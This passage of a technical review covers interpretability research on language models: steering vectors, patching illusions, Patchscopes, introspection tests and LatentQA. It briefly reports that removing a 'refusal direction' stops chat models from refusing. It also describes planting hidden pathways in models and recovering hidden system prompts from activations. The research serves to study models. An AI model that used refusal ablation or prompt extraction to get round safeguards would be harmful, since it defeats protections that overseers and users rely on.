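Asking the model to include the concept worked better than any vector. The comparison between the two columns is more relevant here. A linear probe detects concepts as well as a difference of means does, but steers less than half as well. Choosing SAE features for accurate detection greatly improves detection but doesn't improve steering. A direction that detects a concept well can therefore be bad at producing it.

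A classifier that only counts words and uses no activations reaches a detection score of 0.914. Most of these concepts are apparently easy to recognize from vocabulary, which makes high detection scores less impressive. Every steering method also had a side effect: the model followed the instruction less well as the vector got stronger.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) offers an explanation for the gap between reading and steering. Some SAE features respond to a concept in the text, while others make the model write about it, and features with a strong effect on the output steer much better. In *Steering LLMs?* (2026), Jørgensen and Hansen selected and labeled features using labeled examples, and came close to LoRA's score on AxBench. The low scores for SAEs in the table therefore partly reflect which features Wu and colleagues chose. These results also make it doubtful that each concept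 has a single direction that works for both reading and steering.

### Does the model need the direction?

The obvious test is to remove the direction and see whether the behavior disappears. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, did this with SAE features in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, a task in which the model completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to" with the name that appears only once, here "Anna". Munigety found features that respond to particular names. Removing one of them lowered the correct name's lead over the other name by 0.7, from an average lead of 3.73, so the features have a causal effect. But with fifteen of them removed together, the model still preferred the correct name on 98% of prompts.

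The fifteen features account for only 31% of the variance in the activations, so the model may well get the name from the part they don't account for. The features that distinguished names most sharply tended to have less causal effect (r = −0.56). With reworded prompts or new names, the features affected the output much less, even where they still responded to the text as before.

In other cases removal does work. Munigety cites earlier research in which suppressing a single direction stopped chat models from refusing requests. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) note in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that adding that direction also makes models refuse. If adding a direction produces a behavior and removing it stops the behavior, the case that the model normally uses that direction is much stronger than after steering alone.

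### The subspace patching illusion

An intervention can also produce the expected answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen in subspace patching, a form of activation patching that replaces only the part of an activation along a chosen direction v, which has norm 1:

h(B) ← h(B) + (v·h(A) − v·h(B)) v

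Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first is idle, meaning it differs between prompts but doesn't affect any later layer. The second is dormant, meaning it would affect later layers if it were nonzero, but it is 0 for every normal prompt. Prompt A produces (1, 0) and prompt B produces (−1, 0).

- Patching only the first number from A into B gives (1, 0). The output stays the same because nothing reads this number.
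- Patching only the second number changes nothing, since it is 0 for both prompts.
- Patching along the diagonal, v = (1/√2, 1/√2), does have an effect. The projections are 1/√2 for A and −1/√2 for B, so they differ by √2, and the formula adds √2·v = (1, 1). B's activation becomes (0, 1).

The second number is now 1, which changes what later layers compute and can switch the output to A's answer. The edit did this by using the difference between the prompts in the idle number to change the dormant number, which affects the output. The two numbers aren't connected in normal use, so the result wrongly suggests that the model stores the difference between the prompts along v.

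Steering has a simpler version of this problem, because adding (0, 1) would change the output even though no normal prompt ever changes the second number. A difference of means avoids the problem in this example because the difference between the two activations is (2, 0), which has no dormant part. A vector found by optimizing for an effect on the output can have a dormant part.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case of this illusion in GPT-2 small, on the task with the two names. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching changes the answer. Patching along a direction inside one MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but patching the whole layer, which includes that direction, slightly increased the preference. At least three quarters of the dimensions inside the layer have no effect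 on its output, because the output matrix maps 3,072 numbers to only 768. When the researchers removed the part of their direction that has no effect on the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. The same check on a direction in the residual stream lowered the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%. An effect above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name. They consider the residual stream, where most steering takes place, less prone to the illusion.

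Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They mainly object that the check also rules out directions that are plainly genuine. They use a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input x into the three numbers (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second number plus the third. The output is therefore x, and it comes from the third number. Patching the third number from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. If you first remove the idle part of this direction, the output rises only to 1.8, a fifth of the full increase. This happens because the third number's direction overlaps with an idle direction, a combination of the second and third numbers whose effects on the output cancel.

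Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from real models. The MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the shift in preference is the better measure, because several components often contribute to one answer and three contributions of this size would be enough to change it. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so each direction may just return one particular answer.

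The main disagreement is over whether dividing a direction into idle and dormant parts is meaningful. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the division is artificial in the toy network, since rotating the coordinates would exchange the roles of the directions. They argue that in a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the activations inside an MLP layer with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model. Given the counterexample, failing the check seems like a good reason to investigate a direction further, but it doesn't prove that the model never uses that direction.

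### Activations outside the normal range

In the two-number example, patching produced an activation that no prompt would produce. Steering may do the same, especially with large coefficients. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) showed that several common interventions push activations outside their normal distribution. This is harmless if later layers ignore the change, but it can also activate hidden pathways and lead to a false conclusion about the model. The paper offers a training method that keeps activations closer to normal, but it doesn't offer a general way to recognize the harmful cases.

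Mishra and colleagues proved, under assumptions that fit ordinary trained models, that almost surely no prompt produces exactly the same activation as steering. A model can accept only a finite number of prompts, so its normal activations are isolated points in a continuous space. If you shift one of these points by a vector, the chance of landing exactly on another is zero.

This is less damaging than it sounds, because it would also be true of a tiny random shift with no visible effect on the output. The theorem doesn't address how close steered activations come to normal ones, which is what matters. In experiments on three models with about 1 billion weights or fewer, the two were not very close. Mishra and colleagues searched token by token for a prompt that would reproduce a given activation. The search recovered the original prompt from normal activations. With steered activations it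 failed at the first token, and the nearest match was usually still the original prompt. They conclude that steering a model into a behavior doesn't show that a user could produce the same behavior with a prompt.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often an intervention succeeds through the wrong mechanism. They planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion weights. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, but an intervention could trigger them by pushing later activations into an unusual state. Switching the pathways off showed which successes depended on them. The model had to choose between "he" and "she" in one task and between "is" and "are" in the other.

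Distance from normal activations was a poor warning sign that an intervention had worked through a planted pathway. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures had AUCs between 0.21 and 0.46, which is worse than chance. Interventions that worked through a planted pathway were closer to normal activations than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change was enough to alter the decision through these pathways, while the model's own mechanism often needed a larger one.

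A better test keeps each neuron later in the network within its normal range for the answer the model gave, then measures how much of the preference for that answer disappears. This test identified the false successes with an AUC of at least 0.82 when the pathway pushed neurons outside their normal range. It was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

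In models without planted pathways, the test flagged at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions. These included adding multiples of a difference of means, so the result is somewhat reassuring for steering. But when Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to planted pathways that kept neurons within range, the test caught at most 2.6% of the false successes. It would therefore miss most natural pathways of that kind, if any exist.

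Directions found by optimization deserve more suspicion. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on the planted pathways that push neurons out of their normal range. When Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the most obvious directions in an unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of DAS's successes on the "is" or "are" task also depended on neurons outside their normal range.

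### Is the direction unique?

In the two-number example, adding (0, 1) or (5, 1) has the same effect, because nothing reads the first number. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, extend this argument to language models. For small interventions, adding αv changes the output scores by approximately αJv, where J is a matrix that describes how sensitive each score is to each number in the activation. If there is a vector u for which Ju = 0, then

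J(v + u) = Jv + Ju = Jv

so v and v + u steer identically. Any multiple of u would do as well, which gives infinitely many equivalent vectors. One difficulty is that J changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another.

Their experiments used five traits, including formality and politeness, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Adding a random perpendicular vector to v changed the trait scores by an average of only 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. But the random vectors had norm 1, so the result means little if v is much longer. If v has norm 20, for instance, adding one of these vectors turns it by less than 3 degrees.

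They also compared difference-of-means vectors with vectors from principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which activations vary most. The two often pointed in very different directions, in one case about 123 degrees apart, yet produced similar trait scores. Two vectors with no effect would also produce similar scores, so this comparison is informative only where both clearly improve on the unsteered model.

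Braun's comparison is more convincing. Braun computed vectors for the same behaviors from seven kinds of prompts. The vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. In related experiments in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, vectors from every kind of prompt raised the average score above the unsteered model's. A working sycophancy vector is therefore probably one of many, and its exact direction depends partly on the prompts used to compute it.

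## How does Patchscopes get a model to describe a hidden state?

To find out what an activation represents, Patchscopes copies it from one prompt into a second, which is worded so that the model's continuation should describe the activation. Steering also injects a vector, but its purpose is to change what the model writes. Ghandeharioun and colleagues present Patchscopes as a general framework and call each particular setup a Patchscope.

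### The definition

A Patchscope takes two forward passes. Four choices specify the activation to read: a source prompt S, a token position i, a model M and a layer ℓ. Five more specify where it goes and in what form: a target prompt T, a position i*, a model M*, a layer ℓ*, and a mapping f that converts the activation into a format M* can use. The intervention is

h*(i*, ℓ*) ← f(h(i, ℓ))

where h is an activation from the first pass and h* is one from the second. M* processes T normally up to layer ℓ*. There the researcher replaces the activation at position i*, and the model continues from the altered state and generates text.

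In this report, M is the target model and M* is the verbalizer, although Patchscopes calls M* the target model. M and M* are often the same model, in which case f usually leaves the activation unchanged. The injected vector can also be a difference between activations, as in several experiments below.

The second pass never processes the source prompt, so any information specific to that prompt must come from the activation. But the verbalizer can add knowledge of its own, such as "Paris" when the activation represents only the Eiffel Tower. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that the remaining computation can decode the information from the activation, not that the activation stores it.

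### Two target prompts

The token-identity prompt shows which token an activation leads the model to predict. The prompt repeats several tokens and stops before the last repetition, as in "cup → cup; 42 → 42; green → green; x". For example, Patchscopes can copy the activation at "in" from "The Eiffel Tower is in" after layer 20 and use it to replace the activation at "x", also after layer 20. The model then runs its remaining layers. If the next token is "Paris", the activation contained enough information for the model to predict it without the words "Eiffel Tower" in the prompt. The choice of repeated tokens makes little difference, at least in the later layers.

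The entity-description prompt produces longer text. It starts "Syria: Country in the Middle East, Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", continues with a similar entry for Samsung, and ends with "x". In Vicuna 13B, a chat model built on Meta's Llama, Ghandeharioun and colleagues replaced the activation at "x" with the activation at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" from the same layer. With activations from layers 1 and 2, the model described a country in the United Kingdom. At layer 4 it described a title held by queens, at layer 5 the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and at layer 6 Diana herself. For "Will Smith", the descriptions similarly began with the Smithsonian museum. The model apparently combines the earlier tokens of a name into the last token's activation over several layers.

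### Older methods as special cases

The logit lens is a Patchscope that injects the activation unchanged at the last layer. Only the unembedding comes after that, so the target prompt makes no difference. The tuned lens, a 2023 refinement, does the same but first applies a learned matrix and bias to translate the activation into the last layer's format.

In activation patching, the target prompt is the other prompt of the pair. In the example with the two landmarks, the source prompt S is "The Eiffel Tower is in", the target prompt T is "The Colosseum is in", both passes use the same model and layer, and f leaves the activation unchanged. The framework also covers deleting an activation, by setting f(h) = 0, but it doesn't cover probes, because a probe never puts the activation back into a model.

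### What the experiments found

Ghandeharioun and colleagues first tested how early in a model's layers they could read the token it would output. They used four models with 6 to 13 billion weights and 2,000 passages of text. From layer 10 onward, the token-identity prompt found the model's top token more often than the logit lens or the tuned lens did, by up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. In the first ten layers, all three methods did poorly, and the tuned lens was slightly ahead.

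However, the Patchscope runs the layers after ℓ, which the two lenses skip. An activation from layer 18 might contain only the information that later layers combine into the answer. The result shows that the activation is often sufficient for the model's prediction, but not whether the model had already made that prediction at layer 18.

The second experiment compared Patchscopes with linear probes on 12 kinds of facts, using GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. The target prompts were unfinished statements such as "The largest city in x". Patchscopes did significantly better on six tasks and worse on one. These are some of the accuracies, averaged over source layers:

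| Fact to extract | Linear probe | Patchscope |
|---|---|---|
| Country a food comes from | 5.1% | 63.8% |
| CEO of a company | 5.0% | 47.8% |
| Currency of a country | 17.7% | 51.0% |
| Phase of a substance | 73.8% | 91.9% |
| Sport an athlete plays | 53.8% | 46.3% |
| Category of an object | 65.6% | 54.8% |

The probes could only choose among answers in their small training sets, a severe handicap when nearly every company has a different CEO. The Patchscope also had many more attempts. The researchers injected each activation at every target layer and counted a success if any of the resulting texts contained the answer within 20 tokens. If 30 attempts each had an independent 5% chance of producing the right word by luck, at least one would succeed 79% of the time. Results at neighboring layers aren't independent, so the real advantage is smaller, though it is hard to say by how much. Li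 and colleagues later matched Patchscopes on such tasks with a model that saw only the input text.

A larger model can also describe a smaller model's activations. Activations in models of different sizes usually differ in length, so f has to be a learned mapping. Vicuna 13B's descriptions of names, generated from Vicuna 7B's activations, were generally closer to Wikipedia's than those the 7B model generated from its own activations. The same approach was less effective with the Pythia models, because the larger Pythia model was worse at the task to begin with. Since the score measures similarity to Wikipedia, part of the gain with Vicuna may come from the larger model's own information about the people and places named.

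The last experiment used a Patchscope to correct errors. Vicuna 13B sometimes fails on a query such as "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script", although it can correctly name Microsoft as the language's creator and say who runs Microsoft. The researchers ran the model separately on "the company that created Visual Basic Script" and took the activation at the last token, which should represent Microsoft. They then replaced the activation at "of" in "The current CEO of" with it. This gave the right answer for 50% of queries, compared with 19.57% without intervention and 35.71% with a prompt to think step by step.

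These figures come from only 46 queries, and the 35.71% can't be a share of 46, so that condition presumably covered fewer. A query counted as solved if any combination of source and target layer worked, and a model with 40 layers has 1,600 combinations. The step-by-step condition also allowed only 20 tokens, which leaves little room to write out steps. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and point out that they used their knowledge of where each query divides. The experiment does show that the model often had the information it needed for the answer but failed to connect the two steps.

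### SelfIE

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) developed a similar method, *SelfIE*, at the same time. They put five copies of a placeholder where a user's message would be, and begin the model's reply with a promise to summarize the message. The activation replaces all five copies at layer 3, whichever layer it came from. The entity-description Patchscope uses one placeholder and normally injects the activation at the layer it came from.

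SelfIE also has a way to separate what the activation contributes from what the model adds as it writes. For each token of the description, Chen and colleagues compute

relevance = P(token | prompt, earlier text, activation) − P(token | prompt, earlier text)

Suppose the description is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". If the activation represents only the mountain, "Everest" should score high and "tourist" near zero, because the model would write "tourist" after the preceding words even without the activation. This score would also be useful for Patchscopes, but a high score shows only that the activation made the token more likely, not that the description is true.

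The SelfIE paper tested its method on Llama 2 70B Chat with short descriptions of events in a text adventure. The model had to choose between two possible states of an object, given only the activation at the object's last mention. It chose correctly about 60% to 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, and did better with activations from later layers. A linear probe needed around 100 training examples to do as well.

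### Why can an untrained model read an injected vector?

Nobody trained these models to interpret activations, so it is a bit surprising that injecting one produces meaningful text. Chen and colleagues suggest that layers use a common format because they all add to the same residual stream, so layer 3 could use the information in an activation from layer 40.

Steering offers an even simpler explanation of how a model can describe a hidden state. A vector for "bread" makes the word "bread" more probable, and a prompt that asks for a description gives the model a place to write it. The model doesn't need to detect that a vector was inserted.

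In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used a method called concept injection to test whether models can recognize a concept injected into their activations. Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Lindsey computed a vector for each of 50 words by taking the activation for "Tell me about" plus the word and subtracting the average activation for other words. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, named the concept correctly and remained coherent.

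Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two thirds of the way through the model. None of the released Claude models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", Opus 4.1 answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The vector affected the answer, but the model didn't report the injection. Random vectors had to be much longer to have any effect, and even then the model detected only 9 of 100.

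To check whether an injection simply makes the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey asked unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no, and found no increase in yes answers. Lindsey acknowledges that the models may be making up the rest of what they say about their experience, such as that a thought feels "overly intense".

### Replications and challenges

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of coherent responses but named the right concept in only 1.3% to 13.9%. Neither model reported an injection in the control runs, but Qwen had only 30 of these, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 10%.

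When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. If it could partly read the vector, its errors would probably resemble the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is unusual but often has to guess what it is.

Their extra controls also show how much the results depend on the prompt. At many layers, injection made Qwen as likely to report an injected thought in another model as in itself. At one of the better settings, 29% of its responses claimed that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen reported injections into itself more often than either of these, so some effect remains.

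In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept. They found features that respond to an injection and suppress later features that would otherwise make the model answer "No". Naming the concept depends on largely different computations in later layers. In 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the difference between the two concept vectors and the opposite of that difference both triggered detection, which shouldn't happen if detection were only a push toward "yes" along one direction.

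The original Gemma model detected 10.8% of injections at moderate strength. When Macar and colleagues removed its refusal direction, the detection rate rose to 63.8% and the false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. Models may therefore detect more injections than they report. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found the same discrepancy in other open models, whose output scores contained signs of detection even when their written answers were denials.

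*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) presents a stronger challenge. In Lindsey's experiment, "my activations were changed" and "my state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so a correct answer doesn't show which of them the model detected. Singh and colleagues added trials without an injection, in which they used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's result, often classified these trials as injections. They also failed to distinguish injections from prompt manipulation when "the prompt was manipulated" was an available answer. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection.

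Experiments on smaller models raise further doubts. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) couldn't separate detection from a general shift toward answering "yes" in Llama 3.1 8B, although the model could partly tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) asked models which of nine sentences a researcher had altered. The fully pretrained OLMo 3 32B was right 89.6% of the time when the injection was at the first layer and only 37.7% when it was at layer 6. But a linear probe could identify the altered sentence better than chance even in a network with random weights. Locating an injection may therefore require only a simple readout, and success is weak evidence that a model can report on its ordinary computation.

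The "apple" result is the most relevant to Patchscopes. When a model can't identify what a vector represents, it may output the name of something common instead of indicating that it failed.

### Where readings go wrong

The verbalizer's prior associations can also override information in the activation. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) took activations from sentences such as one about purple broccoli and asked whether the color was green or purple. Across four models, the answer matched the source sentence 18.84% less often on average for objects strongly associated with a color than for other objects. Llama 3 8B gave the right color for only 23.4% of the objects with an associated color, even when choosing between two options.

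The wording of the target prompt also affects the success rate. When Gong and colleagues replaced the question with a few completed examples and an unfinished one, Llama 3 8B's success rate fell to 11.0%, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 48.2% to 18.4%.

Their remedy compares two sets of output scores. One set comes from the target prompt with the injected activation, and the other from the same prompt with the ordinary word "broccoli" in its place:

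corrected score = (1 + α) · score with activation − α · score with ordinary word

Suppose green leads purple by 1 point with the activation and by 4 points with the ordinary word. With α = 1, green's corrected lead is 2 · 1 − 4 = −2, so the answer becomes purple. This correction raised Llama 3 8B's success rate to 56.4% and Qwen3-4B's to 73.5%.

But in these tests, the less expected answer was always the right one. Suppose the broccoli really is green, and green leads by 3 points with the activation and by 4 without it. With α = 4, the corrected lead is 5 · 3 − 4 · 4 = −1, and the method would wrongly report purple. The experiments couldn't show how often the method makes this error.

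Injecting the activation at a later layer can make the model describe the placeholder instead. In Vicuna 13B, the activation for "Paris Hilton" gave a correct description at layers 5 and 6, but at layer 7 the model wrote "Placeholder for a variable or concept". Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination. If the injection happens at layer 7, the earlier layers keep the original activations of the placeholder "x", and the tokens that the model writes next can still attend to them. Injecting early, as SelfIE does, leaves fewer of these activations.

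Vector size is perhaps the easiest choice to get wrong without noticing, because a bad setting still produces fluent text. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) took the direction of an SAE feature that responds to code for handling events, such as a mouse click, and injected it into an untrained model at three sizes. The model described a small hill, then a device that detects events, then a formal meeting. Only the second description is close, and someone who didn't already know what the feature does would have no obvious way to choose it.

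### Training a small adapter

Pepper and colleagues make the readings more reliable by learning the mapping f while leaving the language model unchanged. They train this adapter on vectors that already have descriptions. Some are SAE features with labels from automated interpretation, and others are activations for 49,637 Wikipedia topics with the average activation subtracted. The adapter transforms the vector, and the result replaces a placeholder's embedding in a prompt that asks what the placeholder means. Training adjusts the adapter to make the known description more probable.

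The experiment compared adapters of different sizes on SAE features from Llama 3.1 8B. A lower loss is better because it means the model assigns higher probability to the correct labels of features it wasn't trained on.

| Adapter | Trained parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| f(h) = h | 0 | 4.83 |
| f(h) = αh | 1 | 4.54 |
| f(h) = αh + b | 4,097 | 1.79 |
| f(h) = αh + b, plus a matrix of rank 64 | 528,000 | 1.62 |
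| f(h) = Wh + b, with a full matrix W | 16.8 million | 1.74 |

The bias vector b accounts for about 85% of the improvement, even though it is the same for every input and so can't contain anything about a particular activation. With a zero vector as input, the adapter makes the model write generic descriptions in the style of the training labels. Much of the drop in loss must therefore come from learning what a label looks like.

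The adapter also improves the content of the descriptions, though. In the test on Wikipedia topics, Pepper and colleagues checked whether each description matched the right topic's description more closely than any other topic's. It did for 1.3% of descriptions from the untrained method, 79.4% with αh + b and 93.7% with a full matrix. However, the full matrix transferred poorly to SAE features, and when trained on them it largely memorized its training data.

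Some of the adapter's descriptions were better than the labels it was trained on. To score a description, a model writes texts that fit it, and the score is the share of those texts that activate the feature. In Llama 3.3 70B, the adapter's descriptions scored 69.7% and the original labels 50.0%, but the adapter's descriptions were chosen from six candidates per feature. A fairer comparison is with the 60.4% that the labels scored when there were also five paraphrases of each to choose from.

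Pepper and colleagues' most ambitious test used ordinary activations, which can represent several things at once. Given "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", Llama 3.1 8B answers "Athens" without mentioning Plato. They collected ten descriptions at every layer and token for 500 such prompts. At least one description named the unstated intermediate entity, such as Plato, for 91.0% of the prompts with an adapter and 56.4% without one. Linear probes reached 85.6% with the same number of attempts.

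This again counts success over many attempts. On prompts where both methods succeeded, only 4.26% of the adapter's descriptions named the link, compared with 0.38% for the untrained method. Many of the others came from tokens before the clue, but someone who didn't know the answer would still have to pick it out from many wrong descriptions. The verbalizer itself could also have supplied "Plato" from an activation that represented only *The Republic*.

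The adapters learn to answer only the question of what the vector means. Pepper and colleagues suggest training them on more varied questions, so that a user could choose which part of an activation's content to read.

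## How does LatentQA train a model to answer questions about activations?

An activation from a middle layer is unlike any input an ordinary language model receives in training, which helps explain why Patchscopes readings depend so heavily on the prompt, the layer and the size of the vector. LatentQA addresses this by training the verbalizer on activations paired with questions and correct answers. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced the name LatentQA for the task of answering any question about a target model's activations, with both question and answer in plain language. They call their training method Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT).

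It is difficult to find correct answers to questions about activations, such as "What is the assistant's goal?" The revised version, *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026), addresses this by giving the target model a hidden instruction. The activations should then contain information about the instruction, and another language model can write questions and answers about the instruction.

### Building the dataset

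Each conversation in the dataset has three parts: a hidden instruction (the control), an ordinary user message that doesn't mention the instruction (the stimulus), and a reply that follows the instruction (the completion). OpenAI's o1-preview wrote all three parts, as well as the questions and answers. Some questions ask for a description of the assistant's behavior, and others ask what the instruction implies for a new situation. The control is a goal in 4,670 of the 16,732 examples, a persona in 3,359, and information to remember in 8,703.

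If the verbalizer always received the activations at the control's tokens, it could learn to answer by simply recovering the words of the instruction, because those activations still contain much of the tokens' embeddings. Pan and colleagues therefore mask the control in part of the data, withholding its activations from the verbalizer. The target model still processes the instruction, and attention carries some of its content to later tokens, so the verbalizer has to answer from the activations at those tokens.

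This is how one masked example goes from conversation to answer:

1. The control asks the assistant to "evoke a brief sense of triumphant hubris" in its next reply. The user then mentions being hesitant about setting ambitious goals and asks for thoughts.
2. o1-preview writes the question "How will the model express itself when asked about past difficulties?" Its answer is that the model should recount them "with a flair of superiority and ease".
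3. The target model processes the control and the user's message. The researchers keep only the activations at the user's message, from layer 15.
4. The verbalizer, a copy of the target with a LoRA adapter, processes a row of question marks followed by the question. At layer 0, the recorded activations replace those of the question marks, one for each token.
5. The verbalizer assigns a probability to each token of the written answer, and training adjusts the adapter to raise these probabilities.

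The loss for an answer with tokens a₁, a₂ and so on is

L = −Σ log p(aₜ | activations, question, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

If training raises the probability of "superiority" from 0.01 to 0.5, that token's contribution to the loss falls from 4.6 to 0.7. Some of the drop in loss comes from learning how the answers are usually worded, as it does with Pepper and colleagues' adapters.

Pan and colleagues chose which layer to read from and which to inject into by training a verbalizer for each of 25 combinations. Reading from layer 15 of 32 and injecting at layer 0 gave the lowest loss on new examples, 1.013. Reading from layer 0 instead gave 1.165, and injecting at layer 30 gave 1.269. Injecting at layer 0 leaves the verbalizer the most layers to process the activations.

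One weakness of the dataset is that its answers describe the behavior the instruction calls for, which may differ from what the target model does. If the target ignores the instruction, the verbalizer still learns to report the instructed behavior. The conference listing for *LatentQA* accordingly calls the data "pseudo-labeled", and researchers later found other flaws in it.

### Recovering system prompts and facts

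The first reading experiment tested whether the verbalizer could recover a system prompt, the text that tells an assistant how to behave and that users normally don't see. Pan and colleagues told Llama-3-8B-Instruct to pretend to be one of 25 people or characters, none of them in the training data, and gave it everyday instructions. The verbalizer received only the activations at the user's message and answered a question such as "What is the assistant's most famous discovery?" GPT-4o then used the answer to pick a name from the list. It picked correctly 100% of the time with a mixed list that included Cleopatra and Winnie the Pooh, and 92% of the time with a list of scientists.

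Working from the text alone, GPT-4 scored 2.7 percentage points lower than the verbalizer on the mixed list and 18.7 points lower on the scientists, even though it could read the assistant's reply as well as the user's message. SelfIE, which uses no training, scored about 76 points lower than the verbalizer on both. In one conversation the assistant, playing Claude Shannon, hinted at being a codebreaker, which fits Alan Turing equally well. The verbalizer's answer was specific enough to distinguish the two.

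Accuracy depended heavily on model size. With a 3-billion-weight model as both target and verbalizer, it was 96% and 88% on the two lists, but with a 1-billion-weight model it fell to 30% and 12%. The method also worked on Google's Gemma-3-4b-it, scoring 90% and 80%, while prompting scored 76% on both.

This is good evidence that the persona can be recovered from the activations at later tokens. It doesn't show that the verbalizer can extract information that the target's input wouldn't reveal, because the system prompt was part of that input.

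The second experiment repeated part of the factual test from the Patchscopes paper. The verbalizer received activations for a phrase such as "the World Cup winner Italy" and had to answer a question such as what the country's currency is. Its training data contained no such questions.

| Fact to extract | Linear probe | Patchscope | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 17.7% | 24.3% | 86.9% |
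| Country a food comes from | 5.1% | 36.2% | 68.9% |
| Position an athlete plays | 75.9% | 51.0% | 65.2% |
| Sport an athlete plays | 53.8% | 28.9% | 90.4% |
| Company that makes a product | 58.9% | 28.0% | 71.5% |
| Constellation of a star | 17.5% | 24.6% | 39.2% |

On average, LIT is 38.2 points ahead of the Patchscope and 32.2 points ahead of the probes. The comparison with probes means little because Pan and colleagues copied those figures from the Patchscopes paper, which tested GPT-J, a different and older model. The Patchscope comparison is fairer because it uses the same target model, and the gap is large enough that training clearly helps. As with Patchscopes, though, the verbalizer may extract only Italy from the activation and supply the euro itself.

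Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their verbalizer may hallucinate, but argue that it couldn't score this well if its answers were made up. That argument is reasonable for questions about currencies and personas, but less reassuring for open-ended questions about a model's goals or biases, where the experiments had no reference answers to check against.

### Steering through the verbalizer

A trained verbalizer can also steer the target model, because its loss measures how far the activations are from supporting a given answer. To make a model talk like a pirate:

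1. Run the target on the instruction "Please speak like a pirate." Ask the verbalizer 15 fixed questions about the resulting activations, such as "How will the assistant express themselves?", and keep its answers. These question-answer pairs now define the wanted behavior.
2. Run the target on an ordinary prompt without the instruction, and record the activations h.
3. Give the verbalizer h and one of the questions, and compute the loss L for the wanted answer.
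4. Compute the gradient ∂L/∂h. It shows how L would change if each number in h increased slightly, so moving h in the opposite direction makes the wanted answer more probable.
5. Continue the gradient back through the target's own layers and use it to update a LoRA adapter on the target.
6. Repeat with other prompts.

Step 5 uses the chain rule. If θ stands for the weights of the target's adapter, then

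∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂h) · (∂h/∂θ)

This produces a fine-tuned model that needs neither the verbalizer nor an added vector after training. Activation Addition applies the same shift to every prompt, while an adapter can change the activations differently for each prompt. Taking gradients at each layer from 0 to 15 in turn worked better than taking them at layer 15 alone, even though the verbalizer had learned to read only layer 15.

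Pan and colleagues tested this on CrowS-Pairs, which contains pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they express a stereotype. An unbiased model would find both sentences equally likely, so the difference in likelihood would be 0 and the model would favor the stereotyped sentence in 50% of pairs. They compared LIT with three kinds of fine-tuning: RepE, which trains the weights to imitate the effect of a steering vector; training on unbiased sentences; and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to prefer the unbiased sentence of a pair.

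| Method | Mean difference in log-likelihood | Stereotyped sentence more likely |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.05 ± 0.09 | 64.3% ± 1.2 |
| Prompting | 3.95 ± 0.09 | 67.9% ± 1.1 |
| RepE | 4.38 ± 0.10 | 61.5% ± 1.2 |
| Fine-tuning on unbiased sentences | 4.61 ± 0.11 | 64.5% ± 1.2 |
| DPO | 3.82 ± 0.09 | 61.7% ± 1.2 |
| LIT | 3.70 ± 0.09 | 60.9% ± 1.2 |

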